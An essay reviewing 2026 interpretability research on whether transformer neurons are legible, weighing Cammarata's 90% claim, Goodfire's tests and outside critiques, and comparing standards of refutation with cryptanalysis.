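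*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms that are too small for a paper. Anyone could comment on a result or continue the work at any time, and the community would turn the lessons into guidelines that stay open to revision. The platform would also link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn the claim's followers if any of those proved wrong. The paper cites the two conflicting accounts of group-operation networks, which both passed peer review before a third paper showed that each was partly right.

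Lan and colleagues expect resistance from people who fear that standards will stifle new methods, and promise to keep the guidelines minimal. Finding enough reviewers may be harder. They acknowledge that checking other people's work brings little prestige, and that their platform depends on active users it doesn't yet have. They hope researchers will want to build public portfolios of reviews. Cryptographers need such incentives less, because an attack on a known cipher is publishable in itself.

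### Are most neurons legible?

A recent claim about superposition shows how much these standards matter. Superposition is the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers have long believed this, and this belief is the main reason they build sparse autoencoders instead of studying neurons directly. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they were wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of the best-known evidence for superposition, including a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

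The essay's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

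Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. The second choice makes the claim hard to refute. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", and during training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata treats such additions as extensions of a single job. That may be correct, but an inventive reader can find a connection between almost any two things a neuron detects.

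The answer also depends on whether we look at a neuron's input or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to a prompt about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and to one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That supports Cammarata, although a neuron could pass this test and still do unrelated things on different occasions.

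### Goodfire's tests

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a claim that others could refute. It names three findings that would have counted against its claim: that neurons rarely have identifiable roles, that they respond strongly to things that no short description covers, and that they can't be described precisely enough to predict when they fire. As stated, none of these includes a number, so it isn't clear how many such neurons it would have taken to refute the claim.

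AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Procedure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A second model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy, compared with random text | Whether it can tell apart similar passages |
| Simulation | Switch the neuron off, then put in activations predicted from the description | Repairs 73% of the damage that could be repaired | How well this works for weaker activations |
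| Input synthesis | Use the description to write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens | Whether unrelated text also activates it |

The detection score is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the second model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly predict firing in 95 and wrongly predict it in 4,995, so only about 2% of those predictions would be right. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah for a neuron that supposedly detects Colorado.

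Input synthesis is closer to key recovery, because the text is new and the network determines the result. But it shows only that the description names something that activates the neuron. A description can still pass if it omits an unrelated topic that also activates the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines. These are essential because annotators of BERT had found patterns in random directions as often as in single coordinates, and Heap and colleagues got good descriptions from untrained networks. If random directions passed as often as neurons, neurons could still be interpretable, but there would be no reason to regard them as the network's natural units.

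### Outside checks and critics

Tigges and colleagues report that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter for any particular word. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

Outsiders were able to test this claim within three weeks because the model's weights are public. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose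 from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them.

The 92.2% also leaves out a group of neurons that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that with that group included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% at the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked whether this happens in the model Goodfire used.

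This is consistent with the claim that single neurons are legible, but it suggests that someone who could read every neuron in a large model would still have to read hundreds of thousands of them for each token.

*Media Monitor* reports criticism from three other people. Three weeks before the companion paper appeared, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a person can know what most of the parts do without understanding how they work together. Without a way to measure understanding, Hilton's figure is also no easier to refute than Cammarata's.

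Cammarata accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees that the neurons are probably free of superposition, but expects something like it in the main stream of activations between layers. If so, even perfect descriptions of neurons would leave features mixed together in part of the model.

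To make the 90% claim refutable, the disputed choices would have to be settled before anyone looks at the results. For example, the claim could be that at least 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B can be described in up to 20 words well enough for a judge to separate strong activations from near misses with at least 90% accuracy, in texts the describer never saw. It could add that descriptions of random directions pass this test much less often. If 90% is right, about 180 of 200 randomly chosen poles should pass, typically give or take about four by chance, so a result of 165 would be hard to explain by chance. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure, which will be more convincing if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as one job.

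### Usefulness as the test

Asking whether the descriptions are useful also avoids arguments about what counts as one job. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus from completely reverse-engineering networks to making measurable progress on practical tasks. On this view, a method succeeds if it does something people need, such as detecting harmful behaviour, better than simpler methods do.

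Neurons have had mixed results by this standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with extra training. A team that needed a detector for harmful text would therefore probably train a classifier. That wouldn't refute Cammarata, since a neuron can have one clear function that doesn't match the category the team wants to detect.

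Practical tests let an outsider check the result without accepting anyone's account of the mechanism. Lan and colleagues object that researchers still have to define success. Someone who reports that a method steers a model well, for example, has to choose a benchmark, and the benchmark may leave out the situations that matter in use.

Cryptanalysts count both practical and theoretical breaks as results. The attack on 13-round LEA recovers keys on a desktop computer, while nobody could ever run the attack on seven-round AES. A theoretical break is valuable because it reduces the known safety margin of a cipher that people use. There is no comparable scale for measuring an explanation with no practical application, which is a good reason for the DeepMind team's position. But a method that works on current tasks may fail on future ones, and an explanation might help to predict when. *Datasets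 Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire texts, points out that one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate problems in untested situations.

### Moving targets

Public challenge works well for ciphers partly because they don't change. NIST specified AES in 2001, so 25 years of failed attacks all concern the same function. Cammarata's 90% is for Qwen3-32B, while the companion paper's tests are on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and developers may replace both before many people have tried to refute the claims. A failed attempt to refute a claim about one model is weaker evidence about the next. The indirect-object circuit has had years of scrutiny only because researchers kept returning to GPT-2 small long after better models existed. Researchers could agree on a few open models as permanent targets, but they would then learn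 most about models that hardly anyone uses. Outsiders can't test claims about neurons in the leading closed models unless the developers give them access.

Claims about ciphers are short and cover every input, so one working attack refutes them. A claim about a mechanism in a neural network usually covers a certain kind of prompt, and its author can answer a counterexample by saying it falls outside that range, which is fair if the author stated the range beforehand. A single exception doesn't refute a claim about most neurons, so critics need to test a random sample.

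Researchers can also use an explanation to predict what the network will do, and they can have good reason to believe it after a series of risky predictions has come true. They can't gain confidence in a cipher's security this way, because the claim is that nobody can break the cipher, and such a claim can only survive attempts to refute it.
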